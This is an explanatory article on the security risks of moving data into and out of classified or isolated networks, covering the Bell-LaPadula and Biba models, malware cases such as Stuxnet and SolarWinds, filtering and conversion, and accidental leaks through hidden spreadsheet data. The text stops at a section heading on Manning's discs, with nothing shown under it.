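# Moving data into and out of more sensitive networks: how the risks differ by direction

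## What are the two directions of transfer, and why does each threaten something different?

Governments, armed forces and some companies keep their most sensitive information on networks that are separate from the internet and from their own office systems. People working on these networks still need things from outside, such as software updates, messages and raw data, and people outside need some of what the networks produce. So data has to cross the boundary in both directions, and the danger depends on which way it is going.

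In *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, sorts the main threats by direction. Someone who gets malicious content into the sensitive network from outside threatens its integrity or availability, because the content may alter data and programs or stop them from working. An insider who lets data out, on purpose or by accident, threatens the network's confidentiality.

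The theory behind this split comes from two sets of rules that researchers wrote for military computers in the 1970s. One set guards against disclosure and the other against sabotage, and each roughly reverses the other. An organisation that applied both strictly could move nothing between its networks, which is why real transfers require so much procedure. A company that trains AI models on an isolated cluster of computers also has to guard both directions, since training data and software go in, and logs, results and sometimes the finished model come out.

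### The networks and what connects them

A *security domain* is a network, or a set of systems, that runs at one level of sensitivity under one policy and one authority. When two domains exchange data, the more sensitive one is the *high side* and the less sensitive one is the *low side*. A *low-to-high transfer*, or import, moves data from the low side to the high side. A *high-to-low transfer*, or export, moves it the other way. The terms are relative, so a Secret network is the high side when it exchanges data with the internet and the low side when it does so with a Top Secret network.

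The bluntest way to keep two domains apart is an *air gap*, the absence of any network connection between them. Data then crosses only when someone deliberately moves it, for instance by carrying a disc from one room to another. That person can still bring in malicious code or take out a secret. A *data diode* is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. An organisation can point it inward or outward, and what it protects depends on the direction.

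A *cross-domain solution* is a controlled interface that moves data, or gives access, between security domains under a set policy. Under the Australian government's information security manual, such a system should enforce "comprehensive data flow security policies with a high level of trust". It can be a single appliance, but according to the Australian Signals Directorate, engineers more often assemble it from several parts, including diodes, content filters, malware scanners and audit logs. Typical uses include passing fixed-format messages between military systems, moving business files into or out of an isolated network, and feeding bulk operational data into a classified one. Ordinary commercial gateways also filter traffic between networks, but they are designed to stop everyday attackers, whereas a cross-domain solution for classified systems has to withstand foreign intelligence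 services.

Suppose a few hundred analysts work on a defence ministry's Secret network. A software company has published a patch for the document reader on every analyst's machine, and the administrators have to bring it in from the internet. One analyst has also written a two-page report, with nothing secret in it, that has to go out to an aid agency with no access to the network.

The patch is public, so an adversary who reads it on its way in learns nothing, but one who alters it may end up with code running on every machine in the network. If the report still contains a paragraph of Secret text when it leaves, the ministry has lost that secret. If someone tampers with the report after it has left, the aid agency may have a problem, but the Secret network is no worse off. The administrators therefore want to know who made the patch, whether anyone has changed it since, and what it will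 do when it runs, while whoever releases the report wants to know what is in it.

### System high: why an unclassified file still needs a decision

The report is harder to release than it looks if the Secret network runs *system high*, a long-established way of operating classified computers. In this mode, everyone with an account is cleared for the most highly classified data on the system, though each person may need to know only part of it. Users treat every file as if it had that top classification, so the computers do not have to keep Secret and unclassified data apart, and nobody can rely on them to tell the two apart later. The report counts as Secret as soon as the analyst saves it, whatever it contains.

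A filter cannot safely release a file from a system high network just because it is labelled "Unclassified". The label, the format and the visible text all come from a machine that nobody has certified to separate levels. A fault or a malicious program on that machine could have put Secret text into a hidden part of the file or written the label itself. System high operation therefore rules out automatic release based on a file's features and requires *reliable human review*, in which an authorised person inspects the data and must approve the transfer before it proceeds. This is still risky, because reviewers miss things. Organisations nevertheless let automated filters release data from system high networks, and they accept (or overlook) the chance that someone will exploit the filter to get data out.

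The patch's label also changes automatically. Once the patch is on the network, it counts as Secret like everything else there, even though anyone can download it from the internet. An administrator would need a release decision to send the identical file back. Importing a file therefore raises its classification but doesn't make it any more trustworthy, so a patch that was malicious on the internet is still malicious on the Secret network.

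### The confidentiality rule: Bell-LaPadula

*Confidentiality*, as the Australian Signals Directorate defines it, is the assurance that information reaches only those with authority to have it. In the early 1970s researchers at MITRE, a corporation that did research for the US Air Force, set out to guarantee it on a machine that held several classifications of data at once and served users with different clearances. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, described such a machine mathematically. Their model has *subjects*, which are running programs that act for users, and *objects*, which are files and other stores of data. The function f₁ gives each subject a clearance, and f₂ gives each object a classification. The functions f₃ and f₄ do the same for need-to-know categories, such as the names of projects. A subject S may have access to an object O only if

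f₁(S) ≥ f₂(O) and f₃(S) ⊇ f₄(O).

The subject's clearance must be at least as high as the object's classification, and the subject must hold every need-to-know category that the object carries. Textbooks call the clearance requirement "no reading up". Bell and LaPadula call any machine state that breaks this condition a compromise. They prove, by induction on the machine's steps, that a machine that starts without a compromise will never reach one, as long as the labels stay fixed and every new access meets the condition.

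This is not sufficient, as they noticed themselves. Suppose a program with a Secret clearance may append text to an unclassified file, and it appends a Secret paragraph. Every later reader of that file has the right clearance for the file's label, and every one of them reads Secret text. Bell and LaPadula raised this case near the end of the 1973 report and wrote that the system must prevent it, but they did not yet supply the rule that would. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) gives the finished pair. With sl for security level, s for a subject and o for an object:

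- s may observe o only if sl(o) ≤ sl(s) (no reading up);
- s may modify o only if sl(s) ≤ sl(o) (no writing down).

The model's main achievement is that under these two rules information can move only upward, even through programs that nobody trusts. A ministry may trust a cleared analyst not to paste Secret text into a public file, but the analyst's word processor may contain a hidden routine that does this using the analyst's clearance. The rules prevent the leak because a program that can read Secret data cannot write to anything lower. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International who restated the model in modern notation, counts it as one of the two most influential early models of computer security.

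Bell-LaPadula allows a process on the ministry's Secret network to read the unclassified patch, which is reading down, but forbids it from writing the report into an unclassified mailbox, which is writing down.

### The integrity rule: Biba

The Bell-LaPadula model protects the secrecy of data but not its integrity. It allows an unclassified program to write to a Secret file because the write goes upward, so a program with no clearance can corrupt the Secret network's data or replace its software with malicious code.

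Ken Biba took up this gap in the 1977 MITRE report. The Australian Signals Directorate defines *integrity* as the assurance that nobody modifies information or systems without authority. Biba instead defines a subsystem as having integrity when others can rely on it to follow a clear set of rules about its behaviour. This assumes that somebody has already established that the subsystem works properly, so the remaining task is to stop others from corrupting it.

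Biba gives the example of a database of transport routes between American states. Many harmless programs use it, so there is no reason to keep it secret. But the military's logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, and an enemy who quietly altered it could do grave damage. No single secrecy label suits this database, because a low label gives it too little protection for its importance and a high label stops most of the people who need it from reading it. Biba concluded that integrity needs its own labels, which officials would assign by the damage that sabotage could cause, much as they assign secrecy labels by the damage that disclosure could cause.

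The MITRE report separates direct sabotage from indirect sabotage and explains the difference by threats to a person's body. A direct attack is like an assault with a knife. An indirect attack is like poison in food, where the victim does the eating. A malicious patch belongs with the poison, because the attacker never touches the Secret network and the administrators install the code themselves. For this reason a rule against unauthorised writing would not be enough, and Biba needed a rule about reading as well. The report also treats running a program as a form of reading, on the ground that a machine gets its instructions by observing the file that holds them. With il for integrity level, the strict version of the policy is:

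- s may observe o only if il(s) ≤ il(o) (no reading down);
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s) (no writing up).

These are the Bell-LaPadula rules with the inequalities reversed. To see why they work, suppose a program reads one file and writes information from it to a second. The program could read the first file only if the program's integrity was no higher than the file's, and it could write to the second only if the second file's integrity was no higher than the program's. The second file's integrity is therefore no higher than the first's. The same holds at each later step, so information never reaches a higher integrity level than the one it started at.

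Biba also worked out two less strict policies. Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and it may no longer modify anything above its new level. A server that opened the patch could then no longer update the machines the patch was meant for. Biba disliked this behaviour because a program could lock itself out of files it needed and have to start again from scratch. Under the *ring* policy, levels stay fixed and a program may read anything but may not modify anything above its own level. It therefore has to check for itself whatever it reads from lower levels. Biba recommended the strict policy, and the ring policy only where the strict one proved too cumbersome. According to Young's university lecture slides, *Modeling Integrity*, only the strict policy had much lasting influence, and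 it is what people now mean by the Biba model.

### Both rules at once

Suppose there are only two levels, Low and High, and each network has a single label that covers both secrecy and integrity. The Secret network is High and the internet is Low. Four kinds of access could then carry data across the boundary.

| Access | Data moves | Bell-LaPadula | Biba | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High program reads Low file | low to high | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
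| Low program writes High file | low to high | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| High program writes Low file | high to low | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Low program reads High file | high to low | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

Bell-LaPadula permits only imports into the more sensitive network and Biba permits only exports from it, so an organisation that enforces both permits neither. For data to move from x to y, Bell-LaPadula requires sl(x) ≤ sl(y) and Biba requires il(y) ≤ il(x), where sl is the security level and il is the integrity level. If the two labels are always the same, both conditions hold only when x and y are at the same level, so no data can cross a boundary between levels.

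The 1977 report works out the combination for the general case, in which an object's secrecy and integrity can vary separately. The next table shows what a program may do with an object, depending on how the two compare in secrecy and integrity.

| | Object less secret | Equally secret | Object more secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object more trustworthy** | observe | observe | nothing |
| **Equally trustworthy** | observe | observe and modify | modify |
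| **Object less trustworthy** | nothing | modify | modify |

A program has full access to a file only in the middle cell, where both labels match. The two cells marked "nothing" apply to the ministry. One covers a program on the Secret network and a file on the internet, which is less secret and less trustworthy than the program, and the other covers a program on the internet and a file on the Secret network, which is more secret and more trustworthy.

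### Transfers as exceptions

If the ministry ranks its networks in this usual way, every transfer it makes is an exception to one of the two rules. Bringing in the patch breaks only the integrity rule, and sending out the report breaks only the confidentiality rule. Each transfer is legitimate only if someone first changes a label. The administrators raise the patch's integrity label when they decide to trust it, and the reviewer lowers the report's secrecy label when deciding to release it.

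The models allow such a change but provide no way to justify it. In 1973, Bell and LaPadula proved a second theorem, which showed that a machine can stay free of compromise even if classifications fall while it is running, provided that every new access meets the condition under the labels then in force. So if the reviewer moves the report from Secret to Unclassified, the aid agency may read it and the machine is still, by definition, secure. But the proof would also hold if the reviewer had moved a list of secret agents to Unclassified. The person approving the release has to decide whether a document deserves its new label, and the mathematics doesn't cover that decision.

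In practice, organisations importing data follow something closer to Biba's ring policy than the strict one. They read lower-integrity data but expect whoever reads it to check it first. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends blocking all flows by default and letting through only data that predefined rules identify as good. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar approach. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* summarises it as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves between zones of different trust.

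That picture comes from guidance that the NCSC announced on 21 April 2026, according to its news feed. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross-domain work as a way to understand and reduce the risks in an organisation's data flows from end to end, and warns against treating it as a single appliance that sits between two networks and removes the risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Cyber security* (2026), notes that six new design principles replace the agency's earlier ones, which it no longer recommends for new end-to-end architectures. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC is also retiring its separate design patterns for importing and exporting data, and will replace them with cross-domain patterns over time.

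Cross-domain techniques come mainly from defence and intelligence, but the NCSC now addresses any organisation that expects a targeted attack and would suffer great harm from one. The trade body techUK invited its members to a briefing with the agency on 1 October 2026, and its *Cross domain* event page lists critical national infrastructure among the intended users. An electricity company, for example, may have few secrets on the network that runs its power stations but still have good reason to worry about harmful data getting in.

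### Where the two models simplify

Neither model covers *availability*, the assurance that systems work and that authorized people can use them when they need to. An import can do harm without altering anyone's data, for example if an enormous file fills a disk or a malformed one crashes the program that opens it. This is why the Australian list puts availability next to integrity among the inbound threats. An attacker may also target the cross-domain solution itself, and if it stops working, the ministry can't import its patch or export its report.

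The models also apply to one access at a time, but an attacker can plan several. The Australian list includes the case in which someone imports malicious software to the high side to leak data back to the low side.

The two models are not perfect mirror images. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's report, observes that a program has to read a secret to leak it, but can introduce bad data without reading anything. A ministry can therefore protect a secret from even a malicious program by keeping the secret out of its reach, but has no equivalent way to protect good data from a program that has to write to it. A faulty program will corrupt the data even if everything it read was sound, so the ministry has to place some trust in the program itself. Biba conceded this and left faults inside a program to those who verify programs. The strict policy addresses malicious modification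 from outside and does little about accidents. A Secret network that blocked every import would still be exposed to its own administrators' mistakes.

The most consequential simplification is giving each network the same rank for secrecy and integrity. The result that nothing may cross depends on it, and practitioners do tend to talk as if the two ranks went together. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* describes the high side as the "more sensitive or trusted" domain. The assumption is reasonable for people. The MITRE report argues that someone the government trusts to keep secrets is unlikely to sabotage data, and that grading a person separately on the two is impractical. But the assumption often fails for networks and data. An intelligence service may keep a store of intercepted emails and captured hard drives with very high secrecy and very low integrity, since hostile people wrote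 much of it. The transport-route database is the opposite case. So is the system on which the software company builds its patch, because anyone may have the patch but almost no one may change it.

Suppose the ministry has good grounds to rank the company's build system as equal in integrity to the Secret network, and can verify that the patch arrived exactly as it left. The patch is then less secret than the network and equally trustworthy, so the combined rules allow a program on the network to observe it, which includes running it, and the import is no longer an exception. Exporting the report remains an exception, because an export by definition goes from the more secret side to the less secret side, and the confidentiality rule forbids that whatever the integrity labels are. The ministry can hope to make some imports routine by finding sources that deserve its trust, but every export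 still needs a decision that the data is less secret than its label.

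## What can go wrong when data enters the more sensitive network?

Importing data can become close to routine when administrators have good reason to trust its source. They have no such reason for most files that people want on a sensitive network, and even well-founded trust can turn out to be wrong. Any harm starts when a computer on the more sensitive network processes the imported data.

### How a file does harm

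Suppose an analyst at the defence ministry brings a PDF from the internet onto the Secret network and opens it. Because of a bug, the document reader sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a piece of text but copies in all of it, however long. An attacker who knows of the bug has made the text too long. The surplus overwrites neighbouring memory, including the record of which instruction the computer should run next, and the document reader starts to run instructions that the attacker hid in the file. Programmers call this a *buffer overflow*, and here it gives the attacker's code all the access that the analyst has. An overlong file name can also cause one, which is why the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Data transfer and upload protection* recommends limiting the length of file names.

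Other files need no bug. A Word document can contain macros and a PDF can contain JavaScript. These are small programs that run when someone opens the file, because the designers of the format meant them to. The usual name for them is *active content*, and according to GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), many file types that seem static allow it. (GCSB is the Government Communications Security Bureau, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, and the text is a chapter of the government's information security manual.)

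Imported software is the most direct risk. A patch installer has to replace parts of other programs, so administrators run it with high privileges on every machine that needs the patch. A malicious patch can therefore take control of those machines without exploiting a vulnerability.

An attacker who makes a hostile file has to get somebody to accept it, whereas one who compromises a supplier's update can rely on customers to install it as routine maintenance. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system on which the company builds Orion and added a back door. SolarWinds then signed the software and published it in the spring of 2020 as an ordinary update. By the company's estimate, up to 18,000 customers installed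 it, including US government departments, and the back door was discovered only that December. A digital signature lets anyone check who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but checking this one would not have revealed the back door, because the intruders added it before SolarWinds signed the update.

### Agent.btz

In 2008 someone put an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, made the incident public two years later. Lynn (2010) wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that a foreign intelligence agency had placed code on the drive, and that the code loaded itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected on both unclassified and classified systems. In a talk reported by Garamone (2010) in *Lynn*, he said somebody had used a thumb drive to transfer data from the unclassified network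 to the classified one. Until then, he said, the department had believed that nobody could break into its classified networks.

The first sign of trouble from the program, which researchers call agent.btz, was a signal from deep inside the classified network, according to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response -- and debate over dealing with threats* (Nakashima, 2011). The program was "beaconing", or trying to send coded messages back to its creator. Lynn called the infection a beachhead "from which data could be transferred to servers under foreign control" (Associated Press, 2010). His statement describes what the program could do, but doesn't establish that it stole any plans.

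After the worm got in, the military banned USB devices, according to eWeek's *Defense Department Confirms Critical Cyber-attack*, and Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* puts the clean-up at nearly 14 months. Some of the people involved doubted that spies were behind the worm. Lynn answered that it "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" and declined to give the forensic details. The dispute matters little here, because an ordinary criminal worm would have crossed on the same drive and needed the same clean-up.

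### Stuxnet

Iran's Natanz plant enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of fragile centrifuges. Small industrial computers called controllers run the valves and motors. Engineers program the controllers from Windows computers, which at such plants often have no connection to the internet or even to the internal network. By most accounts, the United States and Israel wrote Stuxnet, a malicious program, to reach those controllers.

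*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two different Stuxnet attacks. The earlier version, which existed by 2007, could not spread by itself. Either someone installed it on an engineer's machine, or it arrived on a USB stick inside a configuration file for Siemens controllers and infected the machine when an engineer opened the file in Siemens's software. Later versions did spread by themselves. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* lists four Windows flaws that they exploited before Microsoft had patched them, including one that made code run automatically from a removable drive. Each copy kept a log of the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Symantec guesses that a contractor or an insider brought the program in, knowingly or not, and that a removable drive carried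 it across the last gap to the engineers' computers.

The earlier version attacked the system that protects the centrifuges when some of them fail. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the control room screens showed no problem. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out. The exhaust valves that should have relieved the pressure stayed shut, probably because the code had miscalibrated the pressure sensors. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to make the rotors break early from strain while avoiding a mass failure that Iranian engineers could have traced.

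The 2009 version attacked the motors, driving the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute up to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which takes a rotor through speeds at which it vibrates and can crack. Langner found that this version suspended the plant's own control code, so any monitoring software would have kept reading the last speeds stored in the controller's memory. This was cruder than replaying recorded readings, which many accounts say this version did too.

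How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain, and Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, considered Stuxnet a possible cause. Langner cautions that outsiders don't know how many controllers the program infected, and that the plant's troubles could have had another cause. Given the intent shown in the code and the timing of the troubles, Stuxnet's makers probably had some success.

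### What an implant can do without a route out

Both programs were *implants*, malicious code placed in a system to stay there and act later. Agent.btz needed a route out to be useful to a spy, but Stuxnet could break a centrifuge without one. Symantec observes that Stuxnet's target computers were unlikely to have outbound internet access, and that its makers therefore put everything the sabotage required into the program. On machines that did have a connection, Stuxnet contacted a server for instructions, and copies inside a plant passed updates to one another.

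An implant with no route out can also do harm without breaking anything. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a 2005 program of that name that looks for high-precision engineering software and alters it in memory so that its calculations come out slightly wrong. The known programs that most closely match what it looks for are tools for simulating crashes, analysing structures and modelling water. It also copies itself across the site's network, which makes it less likely that a second computer would give the right answer and reveal the error. SentinelLABS has not worked out exactly which calculations it was meant to spoil, so fast16 is evidence that someone built such a program, but not that it caused harm.

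An implant can also stay dormant. Stuxnet's pressure attack began only under a highly specific combination of conditions in the plant, which might occur very rarely. A network can look healthy for months after someone imports an infected file, and when it fails, people may not connect the failure with that file.

Isolation does make an attack harder, because nobody outside can see whether the implant works or correct it if it doesn't. Langner notes that a change in the plant's configuration could have made the pressure attack useless, and that Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each group. The implant's makers therefore had to know the plant in detail before they started. Symantec supposes that an insider stole the design documents, or that an earlier malicious program collected them. No secrets had to leave Natanz during the attack, but some almost certainly had to leave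 beforehand, so better protection of the plant's designs might have saved some of its centrifuges.

With a route out, an implant can send back what it finds and receive new instructions from its operators. *W32.Duqu* (Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, 2012) describes a program nearly identical to Stuxnet but meant for espionage, which requires getting the findings back to someone. SolarWinds' back door called out to its operators for instructions, so on a network with no way out it would mostly have sat idle. Some malware makes its own route by hiding data on the removable drives that people carry between networks, which is one reason the two directions are hard to treat separately.

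### The official import rules

American contractors that handle classified information work from a manual by the Defense Security Service (2019), since renamed the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). Its examples of low-to-high transfers are antivirus updates, patches and new software. Every transfer must be logged and carried out by a *data transfer agent*, a trained person whom the organisation has appointed in writing. Once the files are on the disc or drive, the agent scans them for malware on the low-side computer, then scans them again on the high-side computer before copying anything off. Where possible, the two scanners should come from different vendors.

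The agent must also test that the high-side computer cannot write to the disc or drive. This *write-protect test* guards against disclosure, because a computer that can write to the disc may put Secret data on it, and someone may then carry the disc back to the low side. The test does not keep malicious code out. If it fails, the disc takes the higher classification.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires anyone who imports data by hand to scan it for malicious and active content. Data that fails a check goes into quarantine until someone reviews it and decides whether to let it through. Staff must log every transfer and, on Secret and Top Secret systems, verify the full logs at least once a month. Under these rules, a file that passes its scan needs no further approval, but every export from a Secret system must be approved. Similarly, in the United States,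 the manual requires two authorised people to be present only when data moves from a more sensitive network to a less sensitive one, according to DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)* page.

New Zealand's approach relies less on detection. GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025) requires agencies to filter data they import to classified systems through a gateway, using a product designed for the purpose, and advises them to convert the data into another format before it enters the network. The bureau's chapter on filtering adds a list of permitted file types and a check on signatures. It also recommends limiting the resources a filter may use to unpack a compressed archive, since an attacker can build one that exhausts the filter's memory or disk.

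| Step | Counters | Does not counter |
|---|---|---|
| Two malware scans (US) | malicious code that at least one vendor can recognise | code that neither vendor can recognise |
| Write-protect test (US) | Secret data leaving on the import disc | anything on its way in |
| Quarantine (Australia) | a user waving through a file that failed its scan | a file that passed |
| Log checks (all three) | repeated misuse and odd patterns, after the event | the first harmful import |
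| Conversion (New Zealand) | exploits and active content, even unknown ones | false content, and anything in software |
| Signature check (New Zealand) | tampering after the supplier signed | tampering before the supplier signed |

### Why scanning cannot be complete

In 1984 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proved that no program can identify every computer virus without error. A virus here is a program that copies itself into other programs. Suppose a detector D could check any program, always finish, and correctly determine whether it was a virus. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on P's own code, infects other programs if D returns "not a virus", and otherwise stops without infecting anything. D would be wrong about P in either case, so no such detector can exist.

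The theorem rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A detector can still be right about nearly every program that people encounter, and one that rejects all programs never lets a virus in.

In practice, scanning is more limited still, because most of it looks for resemblance to something an analyst has already identified, and a new implant resembles nothing on file. In 2007 somebody submitted an early version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on the same file. Langner reports that no antivirus company understood what it was at the time. The main component of fast16 had been on the same service for nearly a decade when SentinelLABS wrote about it, and only one product flagged it, with limited confidence. Capable teams designed these programs to escape notice, so these cases are weak evidence of how often scanners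 miss ordinary malware. But an organisation with a Secret network has to expect attackers of that kind.

This also limits what a second scanner can add. If two products each miss one malicious file in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. But an attacker can buy both products and revise a file until neither detects it, and the second scan then adds no protection against that file. Stuxnet's makers had clearly studied the antivirus products they would encounter, because the program checked which one a computer was running and chose its method of hiding accordingly.

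### Rebuilding the file, and why software is different

Conversion works without judging whether a file is malicious. To turn a Word document into plain text, a converter reads the letters and writes them into a new file. Plain text cannot hold a macro, and any malformed structure that would have triggered a bug in the document reader stays in the original, which nobody on the high side opens. This works whether or not anyone has identified the threat, and Cohen's result is no obstacle because conversion does not require predicting what the file would do.

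In GCSB's other examples, a presentation becomes a series of JPEG images and a spreadsheet becomes a table of comma-separated values. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends a related technique, *content disarm and reconstruction*, because antivirus software does not always detect scripts and macros hidden in office documents, PDFs and images. Another option is to remove the dangerous parts and keep the rest of the file, for instance by deleting the JavaScript from a PDF. GCSB rates this as less secure than conversion, and it depends on someone knowing which parts are dangerous.

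GCSB claims only that conversion can destroy *most* malicious active content. Converting to a simpler format gives better protection but loses more of the original file, such as the formulas in a spreadsheet that becomes a plain table. Some formats, such as the structured text format XML, gain nothing from conversion, and it is better to check each of those files against a strict definition of what it may contain. The converter also has to open the hostile file, so an attacker may exploit the converter itself. It should therefore run on a machine whose loss the organisation can tolerate. Conversion does not remove a false figure from a report or a poisoned example from AI training data.

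The ministry's patch cannot go through a converter, because the administrators need its instructions exactly as the maker wrote them, and any change would also invalidate the signature. GCSB requires agencies to block all executable files from entering classified systems, which taken literally would keep out every patch. The chapter containing this rule also advises agencies to set up an exception process for blocked file types that someone has a valid need to transfer.

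For software, administrators can therefore rely only on scanning, testing and checking the signature. A test on a spare machine would catch a crude patch that crashes it, but an implant like Stuxnet's pressure attack would have done nothing there, because it waited for conditions that existed only in the plant. Signatures can fail too. Stuxnet's makers signed its driver files with certificates that belonged to two real hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. They used the Realtek certificate in January 2010, and the issuer, Verisign, did not revoke it until July. An isolated network doesn't receive notice of a revocation until someone imports it. If attackers are inside the supplier's build system, as they were at SolarWinds, checking the signature doesn't help, because the supplier itself signs the malicious code.

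Refusing the patch is not a safe choice either, because the bug in the document reader then stays open to the next malformed PDF.

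## What can go wrong when data leaves the more sensitive network?

The analyst at the defence ministry might accidentally or deliberately include a Secret paragraph in the two-page report sent to the aid agency. The Secret network would keep working, and no later scan of it would find a fault, because the harm comes from the paragraph being on somebody else's computer. How the ministry could have prevented the leak depends largely on whether the sender intended it.

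### Spillage and exfiltration

*Spillage* occurs when sensitive data accidentally reaches a system not authorised to hold it. Typically, someone doing their job is mistaken about what a file contains or where it is going. *Exfiltration* is the deliberate, unauthorised removal of data, by an insider or by an outsider who has taken over an insider's account or installed an implant. According to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*, most insider breaches are not malicious and come from staff trying to get their work done, often by working around restrictive security rules.

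People about to send data out by mistake usually want to be stopped, so a pop-up warning that an address is outside the organisation can prevent a spill, as can anything that shows the sender what is in the file. A thief will ignore the warning, so the controls that work on theft limit what each person can read, block copying to discs and drives, flag unusual downloads and keep logs that the thief cannot alter. The agency recommends starting with email and external storage devices because of what it found in its case studies.

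Thieves also disguise what they take. They may save a file under a new name or in another format, remove its marking, translate it, or shrink a page until it is too small to see and paste it into a harmless document. Filters that search outgoing files for the word "Secret" would miss most of these disguises, so they mainly catch accidents, such as an analyst attaching the wrong file.

It can be hard to tell at the time why someone is downloading data. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, attracted attention with his downloads in 2013, but he convinced colleagues that the downloads were part of his job.

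### How a file carries more than its sender sees

In September 2023, UK Cabinet Office officials spent three weeks studying a run of accidental data breaches. The government published their findings only in August 2025, after a parliamentary committee chair wrote to ministers (UK Parliament, *Data security across government*).

The Cabinet Office's *Information Security Review* (2025) found that staff were acting in good faith on legitimate business in almost every case it examined. Many had exported data from a database to a spreadsheet, where the database's controls no longer applied. Others had published spreadsheets with hidden personal data, emailed the wrong person, or revealed recipients' email addresses to one another. Officials relied mainly on public material for the review and had no time to consult every organisation involved, so they may have missed some causes.

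The simplest way for sensitive data to get out is with a wrong or missing marking. If an analyst copies a paragraph from a Secret assessment into a new document and forgets to mark it, a mail filter that looks for markings will let it through. Even a correctly marked file can be sent to the wrong address. In 2023 the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) investigated emails that had gone to addresses ending in .ml, Mali's domain, instead of .mil, the US military's. Some contained sensitive research on hypersonic missiles.

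Hidden data is harder to notice. The Government Security Guidance's *How to Publish Information Safely* lists where it can sit:

| File | Where data may remain |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | hidden rows, columns and sheets; data linked to charts and pivot tables |
| Text document | comments, earlier versions, white text on a white background |
| Presentation | the speaker's notes |
| Photograph | details that the camera recorded, such as time and place |
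| Most types | metadata, such as the author's name |

A *pivot table* is a summary that a spreadsheet program builds from other data, and it often stores a copy of that data. Suppose the analyst counts casualties by region from 5,000 named records, deletes the sheet of records and sends only the summary. The recipient may be able to double-click a total and see the names. An unexpectedly large file is one warning sign.

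In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet that staff had downloaded from a personnel database. A separate worksheet that nobody spotted during checks listed the surname, rank, location and other details of about 10,000 officers and staff. It was online for up to three hours, and the chief constable later said the force was confident that dissident republicans had obtained it. A senior officer told Parliament that recovery and litigation could cost £174–217 million.

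Layers in a document cause a similar problem. A black box drawn over words in a PDF may hide them on screen but leave them in the file, where anyone can copy them. In 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions learned that its redactions appeared on screen but vanished when staff printed the papers. In one set of papers, an ex-partner with a history of domestic violence received a person's address.

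A drive can hold leftover data outside the file that the sender means to share. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. Drives also store files in fixed-size blocks. If each block holds 4,096 bytes, a report of 5,000 bytes takes two blocks, or 8,192 bytes, and up to 3,192 bytes at the end may still contain part of an older file. Anyone given the drive receives this leftover data too, whereas emailing the report sends only the report's own bytes.

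The Cabinet Office recommends converting statistical spreadsheets to comma-separated values before release, because that format has no hidden rows or sheets. The same conversion strips active content from an import. For an export, it only makes data visible, so someone still has to check the file. In 2019 the Cabinet Office published a comma-separated file of honours recipients that included home addresses. A wrongly configured system added the addresses each time it generated the file, and the team, short of time, edited the file instead of fixing the system.

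The officials also proposed that a database's owner label each exported spreadsheet so that only named people could open or forward it. Anyone who wanted to release the spreadsheet would have to ask the owner to lift the label. It is unclear how widely such practices have spread. In October 2026 the government declined to identify the public bodies that had yet to adopt basic practices, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

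### Aggregation

Every item in an export can be harmless and the collection still sensitive. Suppose the ministry releases three documents over two months, each after an honest review:

| Document | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Recruitment leaflet | Units 3, 5 and 8 build bridges under fire |
| Notice to families | Units 5 and 9 will be away in May |
| Catering tender | a naval port needs 600 extra meals a day in early May |

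Only Unit 5 appears in both the leaflet and the notice. A reader with both can work out that a bridge-building unit is leaving in May, and the tender suggests where it will sail from. This information would be useful to an enemy defending a river.

Each reviewer judged their own document correctly. To catch the problem, someone would have to compare each export with everything the ministry had already released and with whatever outsiders could find elsewhere, and nobody can list everything outsiders could find. American classification rules let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that no single item does, but officials can apply that rule only to a compilation someone has noticed.

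Quantity alone can also make data sensitive. A police officer's neighbours may know the officer's job, but a list of 10,000 officers' names lets a hostile group look up anyone it chooses. A database export can create such a list in minutes.

### Manning's discs

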